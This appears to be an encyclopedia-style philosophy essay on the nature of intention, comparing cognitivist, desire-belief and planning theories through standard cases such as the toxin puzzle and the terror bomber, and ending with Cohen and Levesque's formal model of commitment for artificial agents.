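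Ratoff's radical form goes much further in the other direction. He holds that desires are beliefs too, that reasons for action are a kind of evidence, and that a person deliberating about what to do is trying to predict what she will do. Since this means that intentions and predictions both rest on evidence, he distinguishes them by their content. On his definition, someone intends to do a thing when she believes that she will do it intentionally, and that she will do so because this very belief puts rational pressure on her to do it.

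Suppose a party guest decides to tell a risqué joke, knowing it will offend her prudish host. She thinks that expecting to tell the joke will lead her to tell it, and she will have to work out how to tell it. She thinks the host will take offence whether or not she expects him to. Ratoff's definition therefore counts telling the joke as intended and the offence as merely foreseen.

Ratoff describes planning as inference from effects to causes. At midday a man predicts that he will eat a burrito for lunch. The most likely cause of that is his walking to the food truck and buying one, so he infers that he will do those things. Further unconscious inferences lead to a prediction about how his muscles are about to contract, and this prediction makes them contract. But the man could also predict a contraction because a scientist was stimulating his arm, and that prediction plainly isn't a command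 to his muscles. Ratoff answers that a prediction moves the muscles only if it represents itself as the cause of the movement.

### "I intend to go, but I may not be there"

Grice concluded that an unqualified statement of intention implies or suggests that the speaker doesn't think the action doubtful. He imagined a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and a friend who replies that he will enjoy it. When the man adds that he may not be there, the friend is baffled, until the man explains that the police want to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend complains that he should have said that he intended to go if he wasn't in prison, or that he would probably be going. Levy (2018) quotes both the dialogue and Grice's conclusion in *Why Cognitivism?*.

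Marušić and Schwenkler observe that people usually express an intention by saying "I'm going to the concert", the same sentence they would use to express a belief. Assertions express beliefs, so the simplest explanation is that the intention is the belief. They compare "I intend to go" with "I believe it's raining", which people tend to say when they aren't sure enough to say "It's raining". Velleman says that "I am going to do it, but I don't believe that I will" sounds as paradoxical as "It's raining, but I don't believe it".

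Davidson had already suggested that the belief that one will do something might come from saying so and not from the intention. Anyone who sincerely asserts that he will do something has to believe it, but he might have had the intention without being in a position to assert that he will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler object that people could then never quite express their intentions, because they would always be expressing a related belief instead.

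Levy answers that objection by suggesting that "I'm going to the concert" may not be an assertion at all when it expresses an intention. Some philosophers think that "I have a splitting headache" expresses the pain, as a groan does, rather than reporting it, and statements of intention could work the same way. The words "I am going to" don't always express belief. A five-year-old who says she is going to be prime minister is expressing a wish, and an unprepared student who says "I'm going to pass" may be trying to reassure himself. Levy also argues that even if people do assert their intentions, the belief may be something listeners infer from the conversation rather than a part of intending. Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, likewise argues that Marušić and Schwenkler fail to account for how people express intentions.

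The conversational explanation fits Grice's dialogue well. Once the man has mentioned the police, "I may not be there" no longer sounds odd, and his friend has no reason to conclude that he never intended to go. The friend complains that the man didn't tell him something he needed to know. Saying "I'll probably go" also doesn't show that the speaker's intention is weak. He may still be deciding, or he may have fully decided to go but worry that he'll be in prison.

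Marušić and Schwenkler can say that in the second case the man fully intends to go if he is free, and fully believes that he will go if he is free. The intention and the belief then match, but a listener who wants to know how firmly he has decided will have to ask why he said "probably".

### Planning on it

Suppose Petra has decided to go to Paris in February. She will then plan to see her friends in Paris and not in New York, and book a bike tour to Versailles and not to Long Island. Marušić and Schwenkler point out that these plans make sense if she believes she will be in Paris, and are puzzling if she considers it an open question. Wanting to be in Paris, however badly, wouldn't commit her to any of them. Velleman made a similar argument about a flight to Chicago, asking why a traveller who is agnostic about whether he will go should have to buy a ticket, or why he shouldn't book a table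 at home for the same evening.

Brunero replies that nobody has to buy the ticket, because means-end coherence only rules out keeping the end while refusing the means. A traveller who thinks the ticket would probably go to waste can reasonably give up the trip. He can also book a table at home in case he doesn't go, since this contingency plan creates no conflict.

Brunero also denies that people always coordinate by assuming success. When a basketball player intends to make a shot, her teammate gets into position for the rebound. If he were assuming that she would score, he would run back to defend. The shooter may go for the rebound herself. Petra also prepares for failure if she is worried about an airline strike, by avoiding hotels that she can't cancel. Marušić and Schwenkler take this to show that her intention and her belief have both become conditional on there being no strike. Alonso's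 idea that people can rely on success without believing in it would explain her arrangements equally well, so planning doesn't favour the cognitivist very strongly. Levy also rejects the planning argument.

The ban on conflicting plans may be a better argument for cognitivism, although Brunero has a case that complicates it. Farmer Joe grows five kinds of fruit and each day picks four of them at random to take to market, so each kind has a 0.8 chance of being there. A shopper who knows this intends to buy all five. That is irrational, yet she can consistently think of each fruit that she will probably buy it, so a conflict among her probabilities doesn't explain what is wrong with her intentions. A cognitivist can explain it by saying that she fully believes of each fruit that she will buy it, because those five beliefs together contradict what she knows about Joe. But the log-lifter and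 the cyclist seem to intend things without fully believing that they will do them.

### Knowing what one is going to do

Kieran Setiya imagines humming Beethoven's Ninth with no idea that it is driving his wife crazy. He can't be driving her crazy intentionally, at least by humming. In Clark's parallel example about the future, someone is about to open a door when a bystander asks why she is going to let the cat out. If she didn't know there was a cat, she was going to let it out but didn't intend to.

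These examples show that people can't intend to do something they have no idea they will do. But having some idea that you will do something is weaker than believing it. The log-lifter is agnostic about whether he will succeed, though he knows he is trying to lift the log. A cognitivist needs a further argument to get from that kind of awareness to belief.

Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves or inferring it from evidence. Cognitivists such as Velleman and Setiya think they can explain how. If intending to open the door is, or includes, believing that one will open it, the agent has the belief as soon as she has the intention, and in favourable circumstances the belief amounts to knowledge. Levy argues that cognitivism can't explain this knowledge. At the least, the explanation is incomplete, since many true beliefs fall short of knowledge,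 and a belief that isn't based on evidence needs some other support. On Paul's rival account, the agent infers that she will open the door from the fact that she has decided to, and this inference is as reliable as her record of doing what she decides to do.

### From consistent beliefs to coherent plans

Cognitivism would be more attractive if it could also explain why intentions have to fit together. Gilbert Harman argued in 1976 that practical and theoretical reasoning follow the same principle, because both are attempts to make a person's beliefs cohere. Conflicting intentions are the easy case. Suppose someone intends to be in New York this afternoon and also intends to be in San Francisco then, knowing that she can't do both. If intending involves believing, her beliefs are inconsistent, because she believes that she will be in New York, that she will be in San Francisco, and that she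 won't be in both.

Means-end coherence takes more steps to derive. Brunero simplifies Setiya's derivation, using the example of a traveller who intends to go to New York and thinks she must intend to buy a ticket to get there, but doesn't intend to buy one.

1. Because she intends to go, she believes *I will travel to New York*.
2. She also believes *I will travel to New York only if I intend to buy a ticket*.
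3. Rationality requires that someone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, also believes Q. Brunero calls this requirement Closure.
4. She must therefore come to believe *I intend to buy a ticket*, or else drop one of her other two beliefs.
5. If she stops believing that she will travel to New York, she no longer intends to go. If she stops believing that she has to intend to buy a ticket, she is no longer refusing a means she thinks necessary. Either change makes her coherent again.

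The remaining option is the problem, because believing *I intend to buy a ticket* isn't the same as intending to buy one. Bratman and Brunero both argue that the derivation fails here. The traveller may confuse this trip with another and sincerely believe that she has decided to buy the ticket when she hasn't. Her beliefs then satisfy Closure, but she is as means-end incoherent as before. Setiya tries to save the derivation by arguing that false beliefs about one's own intentions are irrational in this context for independent reasons, but Bratman and Brunero answer that it still fails.

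The strong form identifies intentions with beliefs, but Marušić and Schwenkler count a belief as an intention only if the agent holds it because she sees a point in the action. A traveller who works out from her other beliefs that she is going to buy a ticket has only made a prediction, and she could make the same prediction about a stranger. Ratoff's theory is more promising for inferring intentions from beliefs, because he thinks people come to intend the means by inferring them from the predicted end. This advantage depends on accepting the rest of his theory.

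Brunero also constructs a derivation that doesn't require people to believe they will succeed. It assumes only that someone who intends an end doesn't believe that she certainly won't achieve it, a condition the agnostic log-lifter can meet. Suppose the traveller notices that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and believes that if she doesn't intend to buy one she certainly won't get to New York. Closure then requires her to conclude that she certainly won't get there, unless she revises one of those beliefs. If she concludes this, she no longer intends to go. The derivation still doesn't apply to a traveller who wrongly thinks that she intends to buy the ticket. Brunero says that cognitivists may have to accept that she isn't irrational, just as someone mistaken about which means are necessary isn't.

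Brunero thinks that even this derivation doesn't explain means-end coherence, because the rules for revising beliefs favour the wrong response. When beliefs conflict, a rational person keeps those with the best evidence. The traveller can tell by introspection that she hasn't formed an intention to buy a ticket, and she has almost no evidence that she has. So she ought to conclude that she isn't going to New York. If people followed these rules, they would abandon the end in nearly every case of means-end incoherence, but the traveller could equally well decide to buy the ticket.

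This objection seems decisive against the claim that the requirements on intentions are just requirements on beliefs. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that intentions are beliefs, but accept that the requirements on intentions don't follow from those on beliefs. Their position is easier to defend, but they give up the unification that Harman wanted.

### Can a reason to act be a reason to believe?

The prospect of a fun wedding gives a guest a reason to intend to go, but it hardly seems to be evidence that the guest will be there. If reasons for intending differ this much from reasons for believing, it is hard to see how an intention could be a belief.

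Marušić and Schwenkler reply with the case of Daniel, whose friend asks whether he will be at a wedding because she would like to share a hotel room. Her question is about a future fact. Daniel answers it by thinking about whether he would enjoy the wedding, what the journey would cost and whether he has an obligation to attend. He doesn't look up how many weddings he has attended. They think he is right not to, because whether he goes is up to him, and until he decides, the evidence can't settle it. Daniel's reasons concern the value of going to the wedding, not the value of believing that he will go, so their view doesn't imply that people may believe whatever it would be useful to believe.

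Critics say that this makes deciding an acceptable form of wishful thinking, in which a person concludes that something will happen because it would be good. Paul objects that non-inferential weak cognitivism, the kind Clark defends, leaves the belief with no evidence and so "quite ill-supported indeed". Clark answers that only receptive beliefs need evidence. Maggie's belief that she will go down in the third round is directive, and is supported by whatever makes losing worthwhile, such as money for her mother's prescriptions.

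Daniel differs from an ordinary wishful thinker because he can get himself to the wedding, whereas someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny because she has planned a picnic cannot affect the weather. But people have more influence over some of their actions than over others. For example, a smoker may have decided to quit eight times and started again each time. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that evidence of difficulty can give an agent reason to look for ways round the difficulty, without obliging her to predict failure. If the smoker is resolute, she may believe that she will quit, while her doctor should probably expect another relapse. Two rational people can then disagree about whether she will quit, even though they have the same evidence. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to side with Paul.

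Ratoff thinks that people learn from a lifetime of experience which outcomes they pursue as ends in themselves, such as their own good and the good of others. That experience is evidence that they will pursue those ends again, and in his theory their reasons consist of such evidence, so he doesn't need to allow beliefs that go beyond the evidence. Ratoff (2024) defends the same reduction for practical deliberation as a whole. On this account, however, the smoker's eight relapses are evidence that her ninth attempt will fail, and it is unclear how she could rationally form the intention to quit.

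### Expecting to stumble

If expecting to do something motivates people to do it, someone who expects to trip on the stairs should have some motivation to trip. Bratman's version of the problem involves an actor who believes that he will stumble over his lines because of this very belief. He is trying to deliver the lines properly, so a theory that counted every self-fulfilling belief of this kind as an intention would wrongly imply that he intends to stumble.

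Marušić and Schwenkler can say that the actor sees no point in stumbling, so his belief that he will stumble is only a prediction. This classifies the case correctly, but it doesn't explain why a general drive to act as one expects, of the sort Ratoff attributes to Velleman, wouldn't motivate him to stumble.

Ratoff's own explanation is that the actor can keep believing he will stumble without planning how, because he thinks his nerves will make him do it. The party guest thinks she won't tell her joke unless she works out how, so she has to start planning or stop believing that she will tell it. For Ratoff, a belief counts as an intention only if it puts the believer in this position.

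Ratoff then considers a harder case, in which a seer you trust tells you that you will intentionally murder your father because of the belief you are now forming. If you accept every word, you seem to have the belief that Ratoff's definition of intention requires, and so to intend murder because somebody predicted it. Ratoff replies that you couldn't rationally accept every word. All your experience indicates that people do things intentionally only as an end in itself or as a means to one. Nobody kills their father as an end in itself, and the seer hasn't given you any further end that the killing would serve. You could at most foresee that some later state of mind will lead you to do it.

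This reply depends on people having pursued fairly decent ends in the past. A man who has often picked quarrels for their own sake, and hates this about himself, has considerable evidence that he will pick another. Ratoff restricts reasons to evidence that would bring about the action in the right way, but it isn't obvious that this prevents the man's record from giving him a reason to quarrel.

### What the agent's other beliefs leave open

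Suppose Daniel has a brother who is invited to the same wedding and agrees with him about the cost, the company and the family's expectations. Daniel decides to go and his brother decides not to. If Marušić and Schwenkler are right, the brothers now differ in what they believe, since only Daniel believes he will be there. But he acquired that belief by deciding, and nobody could have derived it from a list of the brothers' other beliefs made the day before.

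The list would be more useful if it included "I will be at the wedding", but it would also have to record how Daniel came to believe this. He might believe it because his mother always gets her way, without having decided to go. On Clark's view, the list would have to record something more, because Anna can have the right kind of belief about leaving her lover and still not be on course to leave him.

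Ratoff's theory is the exception, because if an intention is a conclusion from evidence about oneself, an observer with the same evidence could in principle draw the same conclusion. The walker between two equally good restaurants is a difficult case for him. Her evidence doesn't favour either restaurant, and someone with equally good evidence for two incompatible predictions ought to accept neither. Ratoff acknowledges the problem and suggests that one option is to deny that such ties ever occur, because something always makes one of the actions seem a little more likely to the agent. That may be true in real cases, but the walker doesn't seem to need to find out which restaurant she is more likely to choose before she can choose one.

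## Do beliefs and desires together fix what an agent intends?

When Daniel decides to go to the wedding and his brother doesn't, the obvious explanation is that Daniel wants to go more. If every difference in intention can be explained by a difference in belief or desire, we don't need to treat intention as a third kind of state.

### From Davidson to Sinhababu

On Davidson's 1963 account, someone acts with an intention when a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind together cause the action. If a driver has a reason to signal but raises his arm only to stretch, he isn't signalling intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase "with the intention of signalling" on this account redescribes what the driver is doing in terms of his reason, and doesn't refer to any state of the driver.

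Davidson's earlier account treats talk of intentions as a way of redescribing actions, so it doesn't cover someone who intends to review a book but hasn't opened it yet. Davidson came to see this as a serious gap, and in 1978 he treated intentions as all-out judgements that an action is desirable.

Robert Audi had already proposed a reduction that covers intentions about the future. On his account, a person intends to do something if she believes that she will (or probably will) do it, wants to do it, and has no incompatible want that is at least as strong. Audi made exceptions for wants that she has temporarily forgotten. Wayne Davis replied with the case of John, who is pushed out of a helicopter over a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he lands, and he wants to scare them because his arch-enemy is fishing there. He meets Audi's conditions, but he hardly intends to scare the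 fish. Davis therefore required that the agent believe she will act *because* she wants to, and that she expect this desire to move her.

Sinhababu doesn't require her to believe that she will succeed, or even that she will act. On his account, an agent intends an outcome if:

1. She desires the outcome.
2. She believes that some situation will arise in which behaving in a certain way would make the outcome more likely.
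3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would move her to start behaving that way, without further practical reasoning.

The intention is the desire, and the other conditions describe how it has to be connected to the rest of the agent's mind. A desire moves the agent with a force equal to its strength multiplied by the expected rise in the probability of satisfying it. Suppose a basketball player's desire to score has strength 10, and a throw from behind the halfway line would raise the probability of scoring from 0 to 0.02. The force is only 0.2, but with time about to expire there may be nothing to outweigh it. Sinhababu says such a player intends the ball to go in, although she knows these shots rarely do.

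Sinhababu also rejects Setiya's weaker condition, that intending to do something makes the agent more confident that she is doing it than she would otherwise be. In his counterexample, Bridget often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard has lied to her, saying that if she ever intends to bounce, she will sit still and only seem to herself to be bouncing. She is 99 percent sure that he is right. When a demon arrives who eats anyone who isn't bouncing, she starts to bounce intentionally, and concludes that there is only a 1 percent chance that she is bouncing. She would have been more confident that she was bouncing if she hadn't intended to.

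The third condition makes the reduction less useful to an observer than it appears. A commuter may want to be home by six and know that the express stops at her station without having put the two together. Sinhababu says that someone in this position hasn't formed an intention yet. Another commuter with the same desire and belief may have done the reasoning and now intend to catch the express. A list of their mental states could distinguish them by including the second commuter's new desire to catch that train, but that desire is the result of her reasoning. King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks Sinhababu for a clearer account of how intention differs from practical reasoning.

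Sinhababu presents all this as a theory of human psychology. He grants that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions aren't composed of beliefs and desires.

### What plans do

Bratman's planning theory starts from the difference between wanting something most and being settled on it. An agent's strongest desire about noon may be to go to Tanner library, while he is still seriously considering an afternoon off and a concert. If he intended to go to the library, he would be disposed to stop deliberating unless something new and relevant came up. He would also begin to work out how to get there, and at noon the intention would control what he did.

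Intentions also narrow the options an agent considers. In another of Bratman's examples, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening and needs a way to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has already planned to meet an old friend then, so he doesn't consider it. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by comparing speed and cost. His beliefs and desires still determine his choice, but only among the options his plans leave open. Logicians who model intention have started from these roles of intention.

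Bratman calls a person's intentions strongly consistent if she could carry them all out as one plan in a world where all her beliefs are true. He thinks rational intentions should normally be strongly consistent. Planning helps people coordinate, and it lets them decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think or when temptation would distort their judgement.

### Can desires do the same work?

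Sinhababu goes through these roles one at a time. A strong desire may fail to control conduct by itself, but his account pairs it with a belief about means, and such pairs do move people to act. Desires also direct attention. Someone may know everything he needs to get into his house without a key, but not work out how until he is locked out and wants to get in. Wanting to go to the library likewise makes a person notice the bus.

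Sinhababu thinks there is little to explain about why people rarely reconsider their intentions, since they don't usually reconsider their beliefs without a prompt either. Michael Ridge, who also reduces intentions to beliefs and desires, had added a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu objects that anyone with such a desire would keep watching her mind for signs of deliberation, whereas most people just stop thinking about the question. Some people do reopen it without learning anything new. For example, Susie has resolved to leave Robert, knowing exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are, but she changes her mind when she sees him. Sinhababu's explanation is that vivid images strengthen desires, so intentions are only as stable as the desires that make them up.

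On his account, an agent's beliefs about their own future conduct narrow their options. Suppose that at eight in the morning Mike has no wish to go to the library but believes that by noon he will intend to go and will be able to. He won't seriously plan to be somewhere else at noon, even though he doesn't yet intend to go to the library. If Tim intends to stay at a film from six to eight and to be at a restaurant at seven, his intentions conflict because his beliefs about what he will do conflict.

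This seems right about Mike, but it has an awkward consequence for agents who doubt themselves. The forgetful cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore at five but doesn't believe that he will. If an intention rules out other plans only through the belief that he will carry it out, nothing stops him from also firmly planning to be across town at five. A backup plan in case he forgets would be sensible, but firmly planning to be in both places seems confused, and Bratman can explain why.

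Some of Sinhababu's allies also do not fully accept his view. The reviewer of his 2017 book *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shares much of his approach to motivation but allows that people may also act on intentions that are not fundamentally desires.

### Do intentions add reasons?

A defender of the reduction might account for plans by treating an intention as one more reason the agent weighs alongside her desires. Bratman objects that this makes intentions both too weak and too strong.

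Treating an intention as one reason among others makes intentions too weak, because one reason can always be outweighed. A traveller who intends to go to New York, but does not intend to buy the ticket she thinks she needs, is incoherent as things stand, however strong her reasons against buying it are.

Treating intentions as reasons makes them too strong, because people could then create reasons by making bad decisions. Suppose a man has slightly better reason to keep his job than to leave, and irrationally decides to leave. If the decision counts as a new reason, his reasons to leave may now outweigh his reasons to stay, so that he ought to leave even though he was wrong to decide to. This is called the bootstrapping problem, and Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* traces the phrase "bootstrap rationality" to a 1981 paper by Bratman.

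Bratman instead treats consistency, coherence and stability as requirements on planning and justifies them by their long-run benefits. He later adopted John Broome's idea that means-end coherence forbids only a combination of attitudes, so the traveller's intention doesn't by itself give her a reason to buy the ticket.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Bratman's original justification to defending the practice of promising by its general usefulness, and raises the same dilemma for both. If the benefits of the general practice give an agent a reason to comply on each occasion, intentions create reasons after all. If they don't, she may have good reason to keep up a habit that sometimes makes her act irrationally. Bratman has since argued that coherent planning is also part of governing one's own life, which is valuable in itself.

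Some philosophers doubt that there are any such requirements. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argued that there is no distinctive form of rationality concerned with means and ends. Wallace's *Comment on Raz* (2005) summarises his view as holding that reasons to pursue an end are already reasons to do what would help achieve it. In an example from *The Myth*, quoted in the blog post *Instrumental Rationality* (2007), a teacher who believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but doesn't, shows weakness in adopting ends. If he does care, but fails to write the detailed comments he considers essential, he shows the same weakness about means. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of wider doubts about coherence, which Niko Kolodny explored.

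If Raz and Kolodny are right, Bratman can no longer distinguish intentions from desires by saying that conflicting intentions violate a special requirement of rationality. But once people have decided, they may still tend to stop deliberating and look for ways to carry out the decision, whether or not rationality requires it. Someone predicting what a person will do needs to know only that this tendency exists.

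### Ties

The walker midway between two equally good restaurants doesn't fit Audi's account. She wants to eat at each equally, so Audi's third condition implies that she can't intend to go to either. Bratman pointed out a similar problem with Davidson's later view. If intending an option means judging it better than the alternatives, she can intend neither, and if it means judging it no worse, she may intend both.

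A reductionist could deny that real desires are ever exactly equal. Some choices seem to resist this reply because the options are what philosophers call "on a par". Neither is better, and they differ too much to count as equally good. Suppose a woman can't rank a teaching job in Oslo against a research job in Lisbon. If the jobs were exactly tied, a slightly larger office in Oslo would settle her choice, but it doesn't. Chislenko recommends that Buridan's ass drift until one option stands out, but drifting doesn't help the woman either.

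Even so, a desire can be slightly stronger without the agent having better reason to act on it. Sinhababu can say that the woman's desires fluctuate and that at some moment the desire for Oslo is strong enough to produce an intention. It is harder for him to explain why the next fluctuation doesn't undo that intention. In his example, Tanya wants vodka and tequila about equally and changes her mind several times between her table and the bar. People may waver like this over drinks, but many who have chosen between two jobs stop comparing them, even though their desires may be as evenly balanced as before.

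Sinhababu could answer that choosing soon changes what a person wants. Once she has told her family and started picturing the flat in Oslo, the two desires are no longer close in strength. This probably explains much of why people stick with such choices, but not why someone would do so in the first hour, before telling anyone. Experiments with equally attractive options have begun to test whether people stick with a choice when nothing else favours it.

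Dellsén and Sharadin (2017) draw a different lesson in *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass*. People can rationally *do* one of two equally supported things, but many think they can't rationally *believe* one of two equally supported propositions. Dellsén and Sharadin attribute this contrast to the difference between rational intentions and rational actions, while others attribute it to a deep difference between practical and epistemic rationality. On such a view, the walker could be rational in going left even if a prior intention to go left wouldn't have been rational.

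### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

Two agents can also expect the same result and differ in whether they intend it. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints Bratman's version of the standard example. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that he will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this and concluded that the military gain outweighs the deaths. Both want to win the war and expect the children to die, but common sense says that only Terror Bomber intends to kill them. According to the doctrine of double effect, this difference may make one bombing permissible and the other not, but Bratman is mainly interested in the psychology.

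Sinhababu doesn't discuss the bombers, but his account handles the basic case easily. It implies that people intend each event they want as a step towards a goal. For Terror Bomber, the deaths are a step between dropping the bombs and winning the war. Strategic Bomber aims to win by destroying the plant, and the deaths don't help him do that, so the two men have different instrumental desires.

That answer assumes that Strategic Bomber sees no military use in the deaths. Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* points out that the story doesn't specify the bombers' causal beliefs, and asks why Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children if both men believe the same things. If Strategic Bomber also thinks that the deaths would frighten the enemy into surrender, he has a desire for victory and a belief that the deaths would promote it, which looks like an intention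 on Sinhababu's account.

Sinhababu's explanation of how people choose their reasons suggests a reply. A rich and kind king has proposed to Jane. She would like to marry him for his kindness alone, but she can't, because she knows she would have refused an equally kind commoner. For a person to act on only one of two desires, that desire must be strong enough by itself, she must have a strong enough wish not to act on the other, and she must know herself well enough to tell which is moving her. Strategic Bomber could meet these conditions if he would bomb the plant even if the school were empty, and if his horror at using the deaths keeps their military value from influencing him.

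An observer would look for the same evidence on either theory. If the school is evacuated the night before, Terror Bomber needs another target, while Strategic Bomber can fly as planned and feel relieved. Bratman can say that Terror Bomber's plan has lost one of its means, and Sinhababu can say that the bomber can no longer satisfy an instrumental desire. So comparing the bombers gives us good reason to distinguish intending a result from expecting it, but it doesn't favour the planning theory over the reduction.

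### Two targets and one prize

In Bratman's video game example, a player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and she doubts she will hit the target, but she does, through skill. She is ambidextrous, so she then plays a second game with her other hand. She then learns that the games are linked. She wins a reward for hitting either target but can't hit both, and if both missiles are about to strike at the same time, the machines shut down.

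Playing both games can still be sensible. Suppose each hand would succeed with probability 0.3, independently of the other. With one game, she wins with probability 0.3. With two, she wins if exactly one hand succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, and the machines shut down with probability 0.09. In general, two games are better than one whenever her chance at each target is below one half.

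She plays both and hits target 1. Bratman argues as follows:

1. She hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If that required intending to hit target 1, she must also have intended to hit target 2, since she tried equally hard for both.
3. She knows that she can't hit both, so having both intentions would make her irrational.
4. She isn't irrational, so she had neither intention, and hitting target 1 intentionally didn't require intending to hit it.

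Bratman rejects the objection that all she does intentionally is hit one of the two targets. She watches each target separately and adjusts the matching hand, unlike a shooter who aims a single gun at a pair of targets, hoping to hit either. He also denies that the prize justifies having two inconsistent intentions, because she only has to *try* to hit each target, and can do that without intending to hit either.

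Bratman later says that a "guiding desire" to hit each target directs the video-game player's attempts. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that resemble intentions. Bratman's proposal also helps the reductionist, because if a desire can aim a missile, correct its course and end the attempt on success, desires can control conduct without a separate intention.

The player also seems to meet Sinhababu's conditions for intending to hit target 1 and for intending to hit target 2. On his view, intentions conflict when the accompanying beliefs about what one will do conflict. She has no such beliefs here. In the numerical example, her credence in hitting each target is only 0.21. The reductionist can therefore say that she has both intentions without being irrational.

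Part of this disagreement is about which states to call "intentions". But a walker who has settled on the left restaurant can tell a friend to meet her there, while the player can't sensibly base plans on hitting target 1. A theory that counts both states as intentions still has to explain this difference.

### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) suggests that people can't form intentions at will whenever doing so would benefit them, as they could if intentions were entirely independent of beliefs and desires. In its example, a billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. He will check with a brain scanner. You don't have to drink it, and by the afternoon the money will already be in your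 account.

Intending to drink the toxin is harder than it sounds. You could plan to collect the money and leave the toxin alone, but then you don't intend to drink it. Deciding to intend tonight and change your mind in the morning is also a plan not to drink. You could give yourself a reason to drink by promising your savings to a political party you hate if you don't, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and tell yourself that you will drink the toxin.

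Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control. He compares them to beliefs, since evidence limits what people can believe and their reasons for acting limit what they can intend. In his toxin puzzle, you would be paid a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular, similar diagnosis associated with Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah. On this view, reasons for forming an intention must be reasons for acting as intended.

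The desire-belief reduction explains this directly. Drinking in the afternoon can't make the morning's payment more likely, so your desire for the money gives you no motive to drink. The planning theory explains it less directly. At midnight you can foresee that tomorrow you will be free to reconsider and will have no reason to drink. You therefore expect not to drink, and intending to drink would be inconsistent with that expectation.

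Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, asks whether the obstacle to intending to drink the toxin is the lack of a reason to drink it or the expectation that you won't. He imagines that an evil genius will make Ted drink any non-fatal toxin nearby unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to. Ted can also lose an intention only by deliberately abandoning it. He would gain nothing by abandoning this one, so he expects to keep it and act on it. He settles on stirring the toxin into a milk shake at 12:01 and feels as settled as he has ever felt.

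If Ted intends to drink the toxin, then people can intend to do something they have no reason to do, as long as they don't expect to fail. This would be a problem for Sinhababu, because Ted wants nothing that drinking would help bring about. A reductionist can reply that Ted only expects to drink and has described this to himself as a decision. Mele recognises a related difficulty. If Ted drinks intentionally, either people can act intentionally for no reason or Ted has a reason after all, which would disqualify him if he foresaw it.

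David Gauthier held that carrying out a commitment can be rational even when, at that moment, some alternative would make the agent's life go better. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022) quotes a passage in which he sets the condition that she can expect to do better by making and keeping the commitment than she would have done without it. Being ill for a day with a million dollars is better than being well without the money, so someone who accepts Gauthier's view may believe at midnight that drinking the toxin tomorrow will be rational. She could then form the intention and pass the scan, while someone who agrees with Kavka about reasons would fail it, even if the two wanted the money equally and believed the same things about the toxin.

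## How do formal models represent commitment as a separate state?

Kavka didn't have to explain what the intention scanner in his puzzle detects, but artificial intelligence researchers who wanted to build agents that keep to their plans had to be more specific. The best-known attempt is Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), which they meant both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

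Cohen and Levesque took their requirements for intention from Bratman. *Cohen and Levesque*, an online summary of the theory from 1994, lists seven. For example, agents should be inclined to try again when an attempt fails, and they needn't intend every side effect they expect.

### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque's theory has two basic attitudes, belief and choice, and represents each by a set of possible futures. An agent believes whatever is true in all the futures she thinks possible. She selects some of those futures, and whatever is true in all the selected ones is her choice, or goal.

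Intention isn't a basic attitude in this theory. Cohen and Levesque build it from what they call a persistent goal, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the formal definition. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

1. She believes that *p* isn't true now.
2. In every future she has selected, *p* becomes true later.
3. Before she gives up this choice, she comes to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

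For the walker between two restaurants, let *p* be "I have eaten at the left restaurant today". On stone 0 she knows that she hasn't eaten there yet, and she eats there in every future she has selected. Clause 3 then applies for the rest of the walk. At stone −3 a passer-by tells her that the right restaurant is giving away desserts. This gives her no reason to believe that she has already eaten at the left restaurant or that she never will, so she keeps walking. At stone −9 she reads on a sign that the left restaurant has closed for the day. She now believes that *p* will never be true, so she may give it up.

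Clause 3 would also require her to keep walking if she lost her appetite on the way, but most intentions are not that strict. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) lets a persistent goal depend on a reason, such as "I want lunch". The agent can then also drop the goal when she comes to believe the reason no longer holds.

A persistent goal isn't enough for an intention, because *p* might come about without the agent's help. Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. In Chisholm's story, a man runs over and kills a pedestrian who is in fact his uncle. He didn't believe he was about to kill his uncle, so he hasn't fulfilled an intention to do so.

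This belief condition makes it harder for Davidson's copier to do what he intends. He can intend to make ten copies, since he only has to select futures in which he makes them while believing that he will. But if he still doubts that he will succeed as he presses on the paper, he won't have done what he intended, even if all ten copies come out.

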